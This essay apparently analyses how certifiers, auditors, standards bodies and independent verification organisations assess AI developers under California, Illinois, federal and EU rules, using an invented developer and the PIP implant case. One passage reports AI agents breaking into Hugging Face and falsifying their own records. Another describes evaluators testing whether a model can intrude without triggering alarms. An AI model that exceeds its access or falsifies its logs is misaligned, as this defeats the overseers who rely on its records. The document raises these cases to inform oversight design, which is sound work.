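The law is somewhat unclear about what an IVO must do. An IVO is by definition an AI auditor, and an AI auditor conducts covered audits, but another clause states that an IVO need not audit compliance with state law to register. This could be read to allow an organisation that mainly tests models for dangerous abilities to become an IVO as well. Such an organisation would have the expertise in AI risks that the law requires, but a covered audit requires skill in examining controls. The agency may have to settle this when it writes its criteria.

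In this scheme, California's Government Operations Agency acts most like an accreditation body. By 1 January 2028 it must decide what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them and when it will suspend or end a designation. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, poor documentation, security lapses and material misrepresentations in an audit report. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methods, so two IVOs could examine the same developer in different ways.

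The agency must also convene working groups of AI safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies, and others to help identify standards. To avoid duplicate work, it should as far as practicable accept assessments that companies have already obtained for similar purposes, if those assessments meet SB 813's requirements. A SOC 2 report, or even a certifier's assessment, might therefore supply part of the evidence.

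### What the court and the state would learn

SB 813 does not require an audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California, so no developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but neither the fee nor its size may depend on the result.

One reason to hire an IVO is that an audit might help in court. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the court can give weight to evidence that an audit "has been performed" to one of the standards identified under SB 813, but that evidence does not decide the case. Suppose a criminal uses Calder's model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues. Under the early version of the bill, a certificate would have given Calder a presumption of reasonable care. Under the final law, Calder can only show that it had an audit, and the hospital can reply that the audit did not cover the safeguard that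 failed.

The wording covers any audit that "has been performed", even one that found serious faults. The hospital might use such an audit to argue that Calder knew about the danger and did nothing. The clause does not specify which side an audit should favour, so courts will have to decide. A company that fears a bad report may conclude that it is safer not to be audited.

The state may learn little about any particular developer. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. In the report, the IVO must summarise its standards and methods and describe changes to its funding, governance or application, but it does not have to name any unsafe practice it found at a company. It may also remove information to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, although it must explain what kind of information it removed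 and keep the original for five years.

Under the final law, an IVO reports mainly on itself. An intermediate version of the bill would have required IVOs to report on whether existing evaluation resources and safeguards were adequate for the risks they had observed. This would have given the Legislature an expert view of whether the industry's precautions were working, though IVOs would still not have had to report individual companies.

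### California's registry and the Illinois mandate

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* adds that people and companies must register before they offer or conduct AI audits. The coalition campaigns for AI legislation and testified at hearings on both Californian measures.

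Together, the two laws do not require developers to have an audit, but they restrict who may carry one out. Registration, which an auditor needs to do business, is separate from designation as an IVO, which recognises particular expertise.

The registry makes the meaning of "audit" a legal question. Certifiers routinely call their reviews audits, but under SB 813's definition an ISO/IEC 42001 review would not count just because it is called one, since it checks a company against an international standard rather than state law. A registry based on the everyday meaning of the word would cover certifiers too.

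Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. Transparency Coalition reports that the law requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for the auditor's access and for retaining and publishing the results. An auditor examining Calder in Illinois could rely on a legal requirement for access, while one in California would need Calder's consent. Calder also could not avoid a bad finding by declining to be audited. Both states call the assessor an auditor, but the Illinois auditor is much better placed to detect something Calder wants to hide.

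### IVOs in Connecticut and the FRONTIER Act

Connecticut's 2026 pilot also allows for up to five IVOs. Under the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs would audit the largest AI developers.

Designation and licensing both control who may act as an assessor, so the government's role is similar to accreditation. Neither determines what the IVO does. An IVO would be a certifier if it approved Calder's safety plan and gave Calder a status to show customers or a court, and an auditor if it compared the plan with Calder's logs and reported what it found. The FRONTIER Act describes the work as auditing, which suggests the second role, but a law can use that term for work limited to reading documents.

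An IVO's duty to look for unsafe conduct would depend heavily on its criteria. If a law sets no safety requirements of its own, the IVO has to use a private standard or the developer's own plan, and a developer with an undemanding plan could pass easily. A government that licenses IVOs could also require them to report serious danger promptly as a condition of the licence, and revoke the licence of any IVO that failed to do so. Without that condition, the licence would be evidence of the IVO's competence, but the IVO would not have to tell the government anything about Calder.

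A pilot with several IVOs could at least estimate how good they are at finding problems, which a single IVO's report could not do. Suppose two IVOs assess the same developer separately. The first finds six problems, the second finds eight, and four appear on both lists. The second IVO found four of the first's six problems, which suggests that it detects about two-thirds of problems. This estimate would be too high if both IVOs tended to miss the same well-hidden problems, and six problems are too few for much precision.

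### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement, leaves the assessor's function more open than any of these laws. President Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker NVIDIA. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

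1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

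The phrase "auditor or evaluator" covers two different jobs. An evaluator might try to make Calder's model break into a computer without setting off an alarm, while an auditor might check whether past alarms led anyone to investigate. Calder could apparently satisfy the accord with either, although each could miss what the other would find. Desai argues that assessments need both kinds of expertise, because technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) treats assessing, evaluating, auditing and verifying as closely related approaches. It cautions that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

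The accord comes closer than SOC 2 to requiring a search for unsafe behaviour. Companies are supposed to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. To determine whether that control works, an assessor has to find out whether it has failed. Several signatories had already disclosed incidents of this kind, so the assessor could start with those.

But the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design its controls and agree on a narrow scope, and customers could then mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai has a commercial interest in stricter qualifications, because Schellman already holds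 accreditation that newer competitors may lack, but the accord does leave these requirements undefined.

The findings go to the company's board. Mascellino describes no duty to send them to the government, and the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In the *Axios* article *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An outside assessor and a committee of independent directors would be a stronger check than that phrase implies if the assessor were competent and free to report bad news, but the accord leaves both conditions to the companies.

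The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they could end up writing the criteria, hiring the assessors and receiving the results. A certifier accredited to assess companies against ISO/IEC 42001 has less freedom, because a separate committee wrote the standard and an accreditation body checks the certifier's work.

### Which of the seven differences hold

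Standard-setting is distinct from certification and auditing, even when the same organisation has other roles. The AICPA writes criteria and promotes a service that uses them, but writing a requirement does not show whether Calder follows it. Certification and auditing are harder to tell apart.

Certification and auditing differ most clearly in the form of their results. A certificate gives a company a status for as long as it remains valid, while an audit report contains findings about a particular subject and period. Those findings can be mixed, and they stay on record even if the company later improves. The difference matters to lawmakers because they can easily attach a legal benefit to a status. A court can readily establish whether a model had a certificate on the day of an accident, which is all that SB 813's early presumption required. If an audit report contains two serious faults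 and ten satisfactory findings, however, someone has to judge what the report means.

Auditors and certifiers ask more similar questions than the table suggests. A SOC 2 accountant and a certifier both ask whether a company meets published criteria, and an SB 813 auditor asks whether a company's controls meet the law. The sources of their criteria also overlap. SB 813 can bring a developer's own promises into an audit through state law, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certifier has to check whether a client follows its own policies.

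Assessors also vary by degree in how freely they can choose their evidence, and this depends more on their access than on their title. Professional judgement about what to examine is of little use if the company can refuse to hand it over. A notified body with legal powers to access training data may be able to choose its evidence more freely than a Californian IVO, even though the notified body is part of a certification system and the IVO is an auditor.

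The timing of an assessment depends partly on the form of its result. A certifier has to keep returning because its certificate would otherwise become less reliable each year, whereas a SOC 2 Type 2 report covers a past period. But auditors can also return, and some proposed audits of frontier developers would be continuous. Who can see the result does not reliably distinguish certification from auditing either. Anyone can usually ask whether a company's ISO certificate is valid, and a SOC 2 report is private, but the Illinois law contains publication requirements for audit results.

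A duty to tell the regulator about findings outside the scope of an assessment clearly separates assessors who have it from those who don't, but it does not separate auditors from certifiers. SB 813 imposes no such duty on auditors, the accord does not appear to either, and a legislature could just as easily impose one on certifiers. If a certifier with this duty came across Calder's untested model while checking the records of public releases, it would have to tell the regulator even if Calder still deserved its certificate. An IVO in California that found the same model would have no duty under SB 813 to tell the state.

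## Why finding unsafe behaviour is not a certifier's main goal

A duty to report danger helps only if the certifier comes across the danger in the first place. Bova and colleagues suggest that detecting unsafe behaviour may not be the main goal of certifiers and standards bodies, but they give no argument for this. One could argue for it as follows:

1. A certifier sells a statement about listed requirements, so conduct outside the list is outside its job.
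2. Its evidence is a sample, which the client largely supplies and has time to prepare.
3. The law has not generally required certifiers to search for wrongdoing.
4. Buyers want a certificate to separate good sellers from bad ones, which is a different service from catching wrongdoers.
5. A standards body doesn't examine anyone.

All five premises are broadly true, but most of them describe arrangements that a legislature, a standards committee or a customer could change.

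### A statement about listed requirements

Engineers at Calder, the invented developer, used an untested model internally. Calder's certificate covered only public releases, so it remained accurate, and a certifier that never noticed the internal use made no mistake.

Certification could still include a search for unsafe behaviour, because the writers of a standard can make its requirements as broad as they like. ISO/IEC 42006 already requires certifiers to check whether a company follows its own policies, and the AIUC-1 scheme includes simulated attacks on AI agents. A standard could go further and require certifiers to look for any conduct that might seriously harm people.

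Even if a standard required a certifier to search for unsafe behaviour, the certifier could search only for what the standard listed. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, some of them also falsified entries in their own records. If the standard did not cover such falsification, a certifier would have to wait for the standards committee to add a requirement before looking for it, whereas an auditor with a broad contract could start at once.

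Outsiders also tend to assume that a certificate covers more than what is on the list. In *AI Gatekeepers*, the law professor Katja Langenbucher describes a gap between what the public thinks AI certification covers and the narrow task the certifier performs. She thinks this gap makes certifiers more likely to face lawsuits they cannot reasonably defend. A court may decide that the certifier's job was larger than the certifier believed, even though the public's misunderstanding does not change what the certifier agreed to do.

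### Thirty records out of a thousand

Suppose Calder has 1,000 records, one for each time a team started using a new version of a model. In 10 of these cases, the team started before anyone had tested the new version. A certifier's reviewer picks 30 records at random and checks them properly. The chance that the sample leaves out the first of the 10 bad records is 970 in 1,000. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 969 in 999, and so on. Multiplying all ten fractions gives a 74% chance that the reviewer misses every bad record, and so about a 26% chance of finding at least one.

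Suppose an engineer mentions that one team often skips tests when a deadline is close. That team has 100 of the records, including 8 of the bad ones. If the reviewer checks 30 of this team's records instead, the chance of finding at least one bad record rises to about 95%. Without the engineer's tip, the reviewer would have to check about 258 of the 1,000 records to have the same chance.

| Where the reviewer looks | Records | Deviations | Chance that 30 random checks find at least one |
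|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 1,000 | 10 | 26% |
| One team's records, after a lead | 100 | 8 | 95% |
| All records at a company that often skips tests | 1,000 | 200 | 99.9% |

The last row shows why certifiers use small random samples. They mainly check whether a company's process works, and such a sample will almost certainly expose a process that fails a fifth of the time. The same sample could easily miss a rare failure, such as a single untested model, even though that model could be dangerous.

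These figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if the bad records are in the file and recognisably bad. A client that knows the date of the visit can fill in a missing form or remove an awkward one.

A defender of certifiers could reply that the rules do not require them to sample at random or wait for a planned visit. Auditors also have to sample, and a certifier with a good lead would do just as well as an auditor in the calculation above.

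The calculation shows how valuable leads are, though it applies equally to certifiers and auditors. A certifier is less likely to get a lead if the client chooses the guide, arranges the interviews and supplies the documents. It also has less time to follow one, because it sets the length of the review mainly by the client's headcount, before anyone knows what the reviewers will find. Certifiers could correct this weakness in ordinary practice, since a contract could provide for extra days. The legal question is what a certifier must do when the documents it has checked already contain a lead.

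### What TÜV Rheinland checked and what PIP hid

That question arose in the case of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants. PIP appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into its strictest class of medical devices, TÜV Rheinland also examined the implant's design and certified it in March 2004.

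The approved design used a silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using an unauthorised gel since October 2002.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland made eight visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008, announced all of them in advance, and never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants examined. The French courts gave a slightly different account, finding that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits between November 2004 and February 2009. Some of the auditors told investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such a visit.

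PIP deleted its purchases of the unauthorised gel from its purchasing database, and its employees hid the gel when they learned that an audit was coming. But PIP did not falsify its records of the Nusil gel. These showed that purchases fell sharply from 2002 and that PIP bought none in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants.

The fraud ended after French health inspectors visited PIP in March 2010 and found that many implants contained the wrong gel. PIP went into liquidation that month, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud and aggravated deception. The implants were at risk of rupturing early and the gel could cause inflammation, so the French health ministry advised women to have them removed as a precaution.

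TÜV Rheinland maintains that it was also a victim, and the French criminal courts agreed. In its statement *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), it says that PIP gave its auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically concealed the use of a different gel. It adds that the regulations required it to check PIP's procedures but not to test finished implants. By this account, the certifier's task was narrower than finding unsafe implants.

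### When a notified body has to look

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that it was not using an approved silicone. A German appeal court rejected her claim, reasoning that certification served only to ensure that devices met the conditions for sale, not to protect patients. It also considered regular, announced visits sufficient if nothing suggested improper production.

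Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's Court of Justice what the 1993 directive on medical devices required. In *Schmitt*, the EU court ruled in 2017 that a notified body had no general obligation to make unannounced visits, examine devices or examine business records. The directive said only that a notified body "may" make such visits.

However, the Court also decided that this discretion has limits. If there is evidence that a device may not comply with the directive, the notified body must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations, which include deciding whether the certificate can remain in force. The Court reasoned that a notified body could otherwise see signs of a fault and do nothing. Unlike the German appeal court, it thought the purpose of the notified body's work was to protect the people who use the devices. It left the question of whether those people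 could claim compensation to national law.

The Court's rule resembles the one English judges applied to financial auditors in 1896, under which auditors could trust a company's manager until something made them suspicious. The lack of a general duty to search therefore does not distinguish certifiers from auditors.

The rule also has a gap, because a certifier often finds evidence of a problem only by looking for it. A certifier that never opens the purchasing records may never find the evidence that would give it a reason to check them. The French courts had to decide whether TÜV Rheinland could rely on that gap.

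The French courts took years to agree on whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it in 2015. The Cour de cassation quashed that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021). Meanwhile, other claimants had won in Toulon. In February 2021 the Aix court upheld those rulings, which awarded each claimant a provisional €3,000 for anxiety. According to its press release, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the court accepted claims from 13,456 women, so the awards would come to about €40 million.

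In May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had been at fault, with reasoning that closed much of the gap left by *Schmitt*. The auditors had checked the purchasing department, where the records showed no purchases of the approved gel in a year of high production. That mismatch was evidence that the implants might not comply, and it justified an unannounced visit. The appeal court had found that such a visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, because PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel only when they expected auditors. It had also found that the certifier could have confirmed its suspicion just by asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

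TÜV Rheinland argued that the mismatch was much harder to see than this suggests, because its auditors would have had to pick out the orders for one gel among many raw materials, work out how much gel the relevant implants needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. It also noted that the international standards for certifiers, including an earlier edition of ISO/IEC 17021, called for periodic visits and sampling. This is a serious objection, since a mismatch looks more obvious once the fraud is known. But PIP bought none of the gel in 2004, and the court did not accept that following the usual methods excused the auditors from noticing.

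The Aix judges had held the certifier responsible for implants from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have spotted the mismatch in November 2004. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the ruling as contradictory and sent the remaining questions, including compensation, to an appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety*, cite two further decisions from 2024 to support the view that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced visits or follow up suspicious facts.

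These judgments concern notified bodies, whose duties come from EU law. If the same rule applied to Calder's certifier, a model that appeared on the list of models in use but not in the file of completed tests would be much like the missing gel. A reviewer who had seen both records would have to follow it up, even if it was not in the planned sample.

### A legislature can require a search

The PIP case supports the premise that the law has not generally required certifiers to search, but it also led many people to ask why not. Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* describes uncertainty after *Schmitt* about whether unannounced visits were still needed. Two months after the judgment, the EU adopted its Medical Device Regulation, which changed "may" to "shall" for these visits. It required notified bodies to audit manufacturers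 unannounced at least once every five years, and to test a sample of devices or of the manufacturing process during those audits.

The main objection to this argument is that if a law can give certifiers a duty to search, the lack of such a duty reflects past laws rather than the nature of certification. The notified bodies that now make unannounced visits are still certifiers and still issue certificates.

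Certifiers are not required to search for unsafe behaviour unless someone gives them that duty, and many AI certifiers have no such duty. The EU's AI Act lets notified bodies decide whether to run extra tests during periodic audits, much as the old directive did. A certifier for the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 standard has only the duties set by its contract and accreditation rules.

Requiring unannounced visits may also help less with AI than with implants. PIP used the unauthorised gel for more than seven years, so one visit every five years would have fallen within that time. Calder's engineers used the untested model for three weeks, and an unannounced visit at a random time in a five-year period would have about a 1% chance of falling within them. A later visit could still uncover the lapse from server logs, but only if the certifier had the right to see them and Calder had not altered them.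 For a software company, a law protecting the logs and giving the certifier access to them might therefore be more useful than one requiring unannounced visits.

### What buyers want from a certificate

Cihon and colleagues distinguish two problems caused by a lack of information. The selection problem is how to identify a good supplier, and the monitoring problem is how to tell whether a supplier is keeping its agreements. A certificate is most obviously useful for selection. A hospital choosing between two AI developers can pick the certified one without learning what the other did wrong. If careless developers never apply because they expect to fail, the certificate can be very useful to the hospital even though the certifier has found no unsafe behaviour.

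A certifier may even profit most by revealing very little. In *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999), the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a certifier with no competitors in a market where sellers know the quality of their products but buyers do not. The certifier can measure quality perfectly, and it announces its fee and what it will reveal before sellers decide whether to apply. Lizzeri found that the certifier reveals only the minimum needed for worthwhile sales to happen, yet keeps a large share of the value its information creates.

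A simplified example shows why. Suppose three sellers have products worth $0, $50 and $100 to buyers, who cannot tell them apart and assume that any product without a certificate is worthless. The certifier offers a certificate to anyone who pays. If all three sellers buy one, certified products are worth $50 on average, so buyers will pay $50 for each. Even the seller of the worthless product gains by paying a fee just below $50, and the certifier collects almost $150 in total.

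If the certifier published each product's exact value instead, the worst seller would not pay. The certifier could charge the other two sellers almost $50 each, or only the best seller almost $100, and would collect almost $100 either way. If it rejected only the worst product without publishing exact values, it could charge the other two sellers almost $75 each. It would collect almost $150 again, so it would gain nothing by being stricter.

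The result changes if the worst product harms its buyer. Suppose it leaves the buyer $30 worse off. Certifying all three products then brings in at most $120, because their average value is $40. Rejecting the worst one still brings in almost $150, so a certifier that cares only about profit would reject it.

But if the $30 of harm falls on strangers, buyers value the product at $0, as before, and the certifier again gains nothing by rejecting it. Many of the dangers of AI also fall on strangers. If a criminal uses Calder's model to attack a hospital, Calder's other customers may lose nothing. They may want a certificate that the model is reliable and keeps their data private, and care much less about whether it helps criminals.

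Lizzeri's model assumes a single certifier, but real certifiers usually have competitors. He also showed that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything they know, since sellers with good products may prefer a certifier that proves their quality. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers are less likely to do this, because they all use the same standard and issue much the same certificate. They can more easily compete by charging less or by being easier to satisfy than by revealing more.

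*Honest certification and the threat of capture* (2005), by Roland Strausz, models a market in which the seller of a bad product can bribe the certifier to approve it. If buyers catch the certifier cheating, it loses its reputation and its future profits, so it stays honest only if those profits are worth more to it than the bribe.

For example, suppose a certifier makes $2 million a year in profit from honest work. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, those profits are worth about $20 million today, and it will refuse any smaller bribe if buyers are certain to find out. If competition cuts its profit to $500,000 a year, a bribe of just over $5 million is enough. If buyers also have only a one-in-ten chance of finding out, about $500,000 is enough. A promise of more business could have the same effect as a cash bribe.

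Strausz concluded that honest certification requires high prices and tends towards monopoly. Competition may therefore give each certifier less reason to be honest, even if it makes certifiers reveal more, as Lizzeri found. New AI certifiers are especially exposed to this problem. Langenbucher points out in *AI Gatekeepers* that new entrants have little reputation to lose, which gives them a rational incentive to issue overly positive certificates.

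Neither model proves that real certifiers behave this way, and some evidence is more favourable to them. Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, which found that certified companies were more likely to have the practices the standard describes. Companies with those practices also tended to perform better environmentally. Cihon and colleagues argue that a good certification scheme encourages companies to improve because they "get credit for it if they do and get caught if they do not".

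The best argument against separating certification from auditing is that a certificate wrongdoers could easily obtain would not help buyers choose. A certifier does have to detect some failures, but only enough to keep the certificate informative, and only those that matter to the people who rely on it. The ISO 14001 studies do not show that certifiers found much wrongdoing, since well-run companies may have been more likely to apply.

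### A standards body has nobody to inspect

Finding unsafe behaviour is most clearly not the main goal of an organisation that only writes standards, since it has no clients to visit and no right to see a company's records.

This is a problem for Bova and colleagues' suggestion that their model also applies to standards bodies. In the model, an auditor can raise its chance of revealing an unsafe company by paying for better tools and staff. A standards body that spends more may write a better standard, but its own chance of revealing an unsafe company remains zero. The model would fit only if it treated the standards body and the assessors who use its standards as a single organisation.

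Committee members may still know about unsafe conduct. Many work for AI companies, and others have studied them closely. Medzini argues that the groups involved in standard setting and conformity assessment know their procedures and routines well enough to provide more effective assurance than a central authority, and that they can protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Part of the evidence comes from interviews and workshops in which intermediaries discussed the strengths and weaknesses of relying on outside assessors, so it may favour their own work.

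Even if Medzini is right, protecting people is not the same as detecting violations. If an engineer on JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards, knows that companies often skip a test, they can propose a stricter requirement. But the committee cannot investigate the engineer's employer, so the engineer would have to take the matter to a regulator or a journalist, like any other employee.

### Three meanings of "not the main goal"

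Bova and colleagues' phrase could mean that certifiers do not intend to find unsafe behaviour, are not paid to find it, or cannot find it with their methods. The evidence for each of these claims is different.

The argument leaves open what certifiers intend. Many of their staff may hope to prevent harm, and the EU's Court of Justice held that the purpose of a notified body's work was to protect users. TÜV Rheinland could share that purpose and still see its own task as narrow, believing that its part was to check procedures and that regulators or PIP would do the rest. Intentions also vary between certifiers, and a law can give them new duties.

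Certifiers' methods can find unsafe behaviour. In the example above, a random sample of 30 records has a 26% chance of exposing a rare deviation and is almost certain to expose a common one. The French courts concluded that TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have uncovered PIP's fraud by following up on what was in the purchasing records. Ordinary certification is weak at finding rare or hidden misconduct, but certifiers can strengthen it with leads, surprise visits and their own tests.

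A certifier's client normally pays for an assessment that it hopes will lead to a certificate, not for the discovery of unsafe behaviour. An alarming discovery does not increase the fee, and the certifier may lose the client because of it. Buyers of the certified product give the certifier some reason to be strict, but mainly about faults that would affect them. There are exceptions. AIUC-1 includes payment for simulated attacks, and the PIP judgments show that courts can make it expensive for a certifier to miss what it should have seen.

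Many auditors are not paid to find unsafe behaviour either. In Bova and colleagues' model, an auditor who invests in better detection earns less than one who does not, unless the government makes up the difference. Lack of payment therefore explains why a certifier may not look hard for unsafe behaviour, but it does not show that an auditor hired by the same company would look any harder. Detection is impossible only for a body that does nothing but write standards, however much it is paid.

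## How standards and certificates can make deviations easier to see

A standards body doesn't inspect companies, but its documents can help other people notice when a company breaks a rule. Bova and colleagues suggest that certifiers may help with this too, but they don't explain how. The most plausible mechanisms involve shared requirements, records, signed statements, and refused or missing certificates. They all depend on someone seeing the deviation and being able to act on it, and that person is often not the customer who trusts the certificate.

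### A failure that anyone can name

Suppose an engineer at Calder, the invented developer, thinks the company hasn't tested its newest model enough, and her manager disagrees. An outsider has little reason to take her side. But if Calder has adopted a standard that requires a signed test record for every model before release, and this model has none, she can point to the missing record. A certifier can write it up as a nonconformity, and a regulator who knows little about AI can understand it.

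Standards also make it easier to compare companies. If ten developers publish their safety tests in ten formats, readers may not notice that one of them left out cyberattacks. If all ten fill in the same form, readers can easily see that one developer left the cyberattack section blank.

Standards and certificates best expose failures that are easy to describe, which aren't always the dangerous ones. Edelman (2009) notes in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that TRUSTe, an American organisation that charged websites for privacy seals, at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. This requirement would have exposed a site with no policy, but not one whose policy let it sell every visitor's address. A narrow requirement can even make such practices harder to notice if assessors stop looking once it is met.

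### Records that people can use later

Required records can help people who had no part in the original assessment. Suppose a shop's face-recognition system wrongly identifies a customer as a thief, and she sues eight months later. If the system logged its version and its confidence in the match, the court can check whether the shop acted on a weak match. Without the log, the court would have to rely on what the shop and the developer chose to disclose. An employee who reports a concern is also more convincing if they can point to a log instead of relying on their memory of a meeting.

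Someone still has to read the records, as the PIP breast-implant case showed, and companies have reasons to keep fewer of them. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) describes this problem with ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, whose outside audits can uncover legal violations that regulators may then punish. About 25 US states had laws protecting companies that promptly disclosed and corrected violations found in audits.

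In Potoski and Prakash's data, these laws had no detectable effect on whether a facility sought certification. Fear of creating evidence may therefore keep few companies out of a scheme, but it could still affect what they write down after joining.

### Signed statements

When a company signs a statement about its product, others can hold the company to it. Article 47 of the amended AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of each high-risk system to sign a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must keep the declaration available to the authorities for ten years. By drawing it up, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance. This applies even to providers that assess their own systems.

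Suppose the maker of software that ranks job applicants signs a declaration of compliance, and an authority later obtains an internal test showing that the company knew the software was failing a requirement. The company can't easily argue that it never claimed to comply. The person who has to sign also has a reason to ask about the test results before signing.

A penalty deters a company less when violations are unlikely to be discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, a €10 million fine has an expected cost of €500,000, which a company might accept as a business expense. A certifier can lower the chance of discovery further by vouching for the company.

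Gratis Internet's privacy policy promised not to share its users' details. After users complained in 2004, its certifier, TRUSTe, investigated and cleared the company. According to Edelman, litigation by New York's attorney general later revealed that Gratis had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users. The written policy made the deviation easy to identify once the sale came to light, but TRUSTe had missed it when it investigated.

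### Who learns that an AI system has failed

Articles 44 and 45 of the AI Act deal with certificates that notified bodies issue, refuse or take back. Article 44, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 44* page, requires a notified body to suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate if it finds that the certified system no longer meets the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider can appeal.

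*Article 45*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires notified bodies to report every refusal, restriction, suspension and withdrawal to the *notifying authority*, the national authority that monitors them. They must also warn other notified bodies about negative results. Otherwise they must keep what they learn confidential, and neither article requires them to tell the public.

| Event | National authority | Other notified bodies | Public |
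|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body issues a certificate | Told | Told on request | Can see it in an EU database, for most systems in listed areas |
| Notified body refuses a certificate | Told | Told | Not told |
| Notified body suspends or withdraws a certificate | Told | Told | Not told directly |

The EU database is useful mainly for confirming that a system has been certified. Providers of most high-risk systems in the listed areas, such as employment and education, must register them before sale. If a notified body has issued a certificate, the entry includes its number, its expiry date and a scanned copy. A provider whose application failed has no certified system to sell, so the system may not appear in the database.

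The entry also has a status field, which shows whether a system is on the market, no longer on the market or recalled, but the field has no option for a suspended certificate. Providers must keep their entries up to date, so a reader might notice that a certificate had disappeared, but only by checking the entry before and after the change.

The gaps are larger for biometric systems used in policing, migration, asylum and border control, whose entries go into a non-public section of the database and omit the certificate details. Most other providers in the listed areas assess themselves, so their entries will have no certificate to show, and readers cannot infer anything about the quality of their systems from the lack of one.

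The rules make it harder for a provider to shop around for a lenient assessor. The provider must declare in writing that it has not made the same application to another notified body. If one body refuses, the others hear about it, including any that might have overlooked the deviation. The provider therefore can't quietly try again elsewhere.

Articles 44 and 45 have applied since 2 August 2026, but they have no track record yet. The requirements that the certificates cover will not apply before December 2027.

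### How much a certificate reveals

A calculation shows why it matters who hears about refusals. Suppose 1,000 AI developers apply for a certificate and 200 of them do not comply with the standard. Certifiers pass 95% of the compliant applicants and 60% of the non-compliant ones.

| Result | Compliant | Non-compliant | Chance that a developer with this result is non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 760 | 120 | 120 out of 880, or about 14% |
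| Refusal | 40 | 80 | 80 out of 120, or about 67% |

A customer who knows nothing about a developer should put the chance of non-compliance at 20%, or odds of one to four. Learning that the developer has a certificate multiplies those odds by 60/95, or about 0.63, which lowers the chance only to about 14%. Learning that it was refused one multiplies the original odds by 40/5, or 8, which raises the chance to about 67%.

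Most customers see only that a developer has no certificate, and can't tell whether a certifier refused it or it never applied. Suppose that only half of the 1,000 developers apply, and that 20% are non-compliant both among those that apply and among those that don't. There are then 560 developers without a certificate, 500 that never applied and 60 that certifiers refused. Of these 560, 140 are non-compliant, which is 25%. The strong warning that a refusal gives is nearly lost, because customers can't distinguish the refused developers from the many that didn't apply.

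The results also depend on how strict certifiers are, whether a refused developer can try again, and who applies. The table shows the results of changing one of these at a time.

| Assumption | Chance of non-compliance with a certificate | Chance of non-compliance after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14% | 67% |
| Certifiers pass only 20% of non-compliant applicants | 5% | 80% |
| Every refused developer tries a second certifier, which decides independently | 17% | 94%, if both refuse |
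| 80% of non-compliant developers apply, but only 40% of compliant ones | 24% | 80% |

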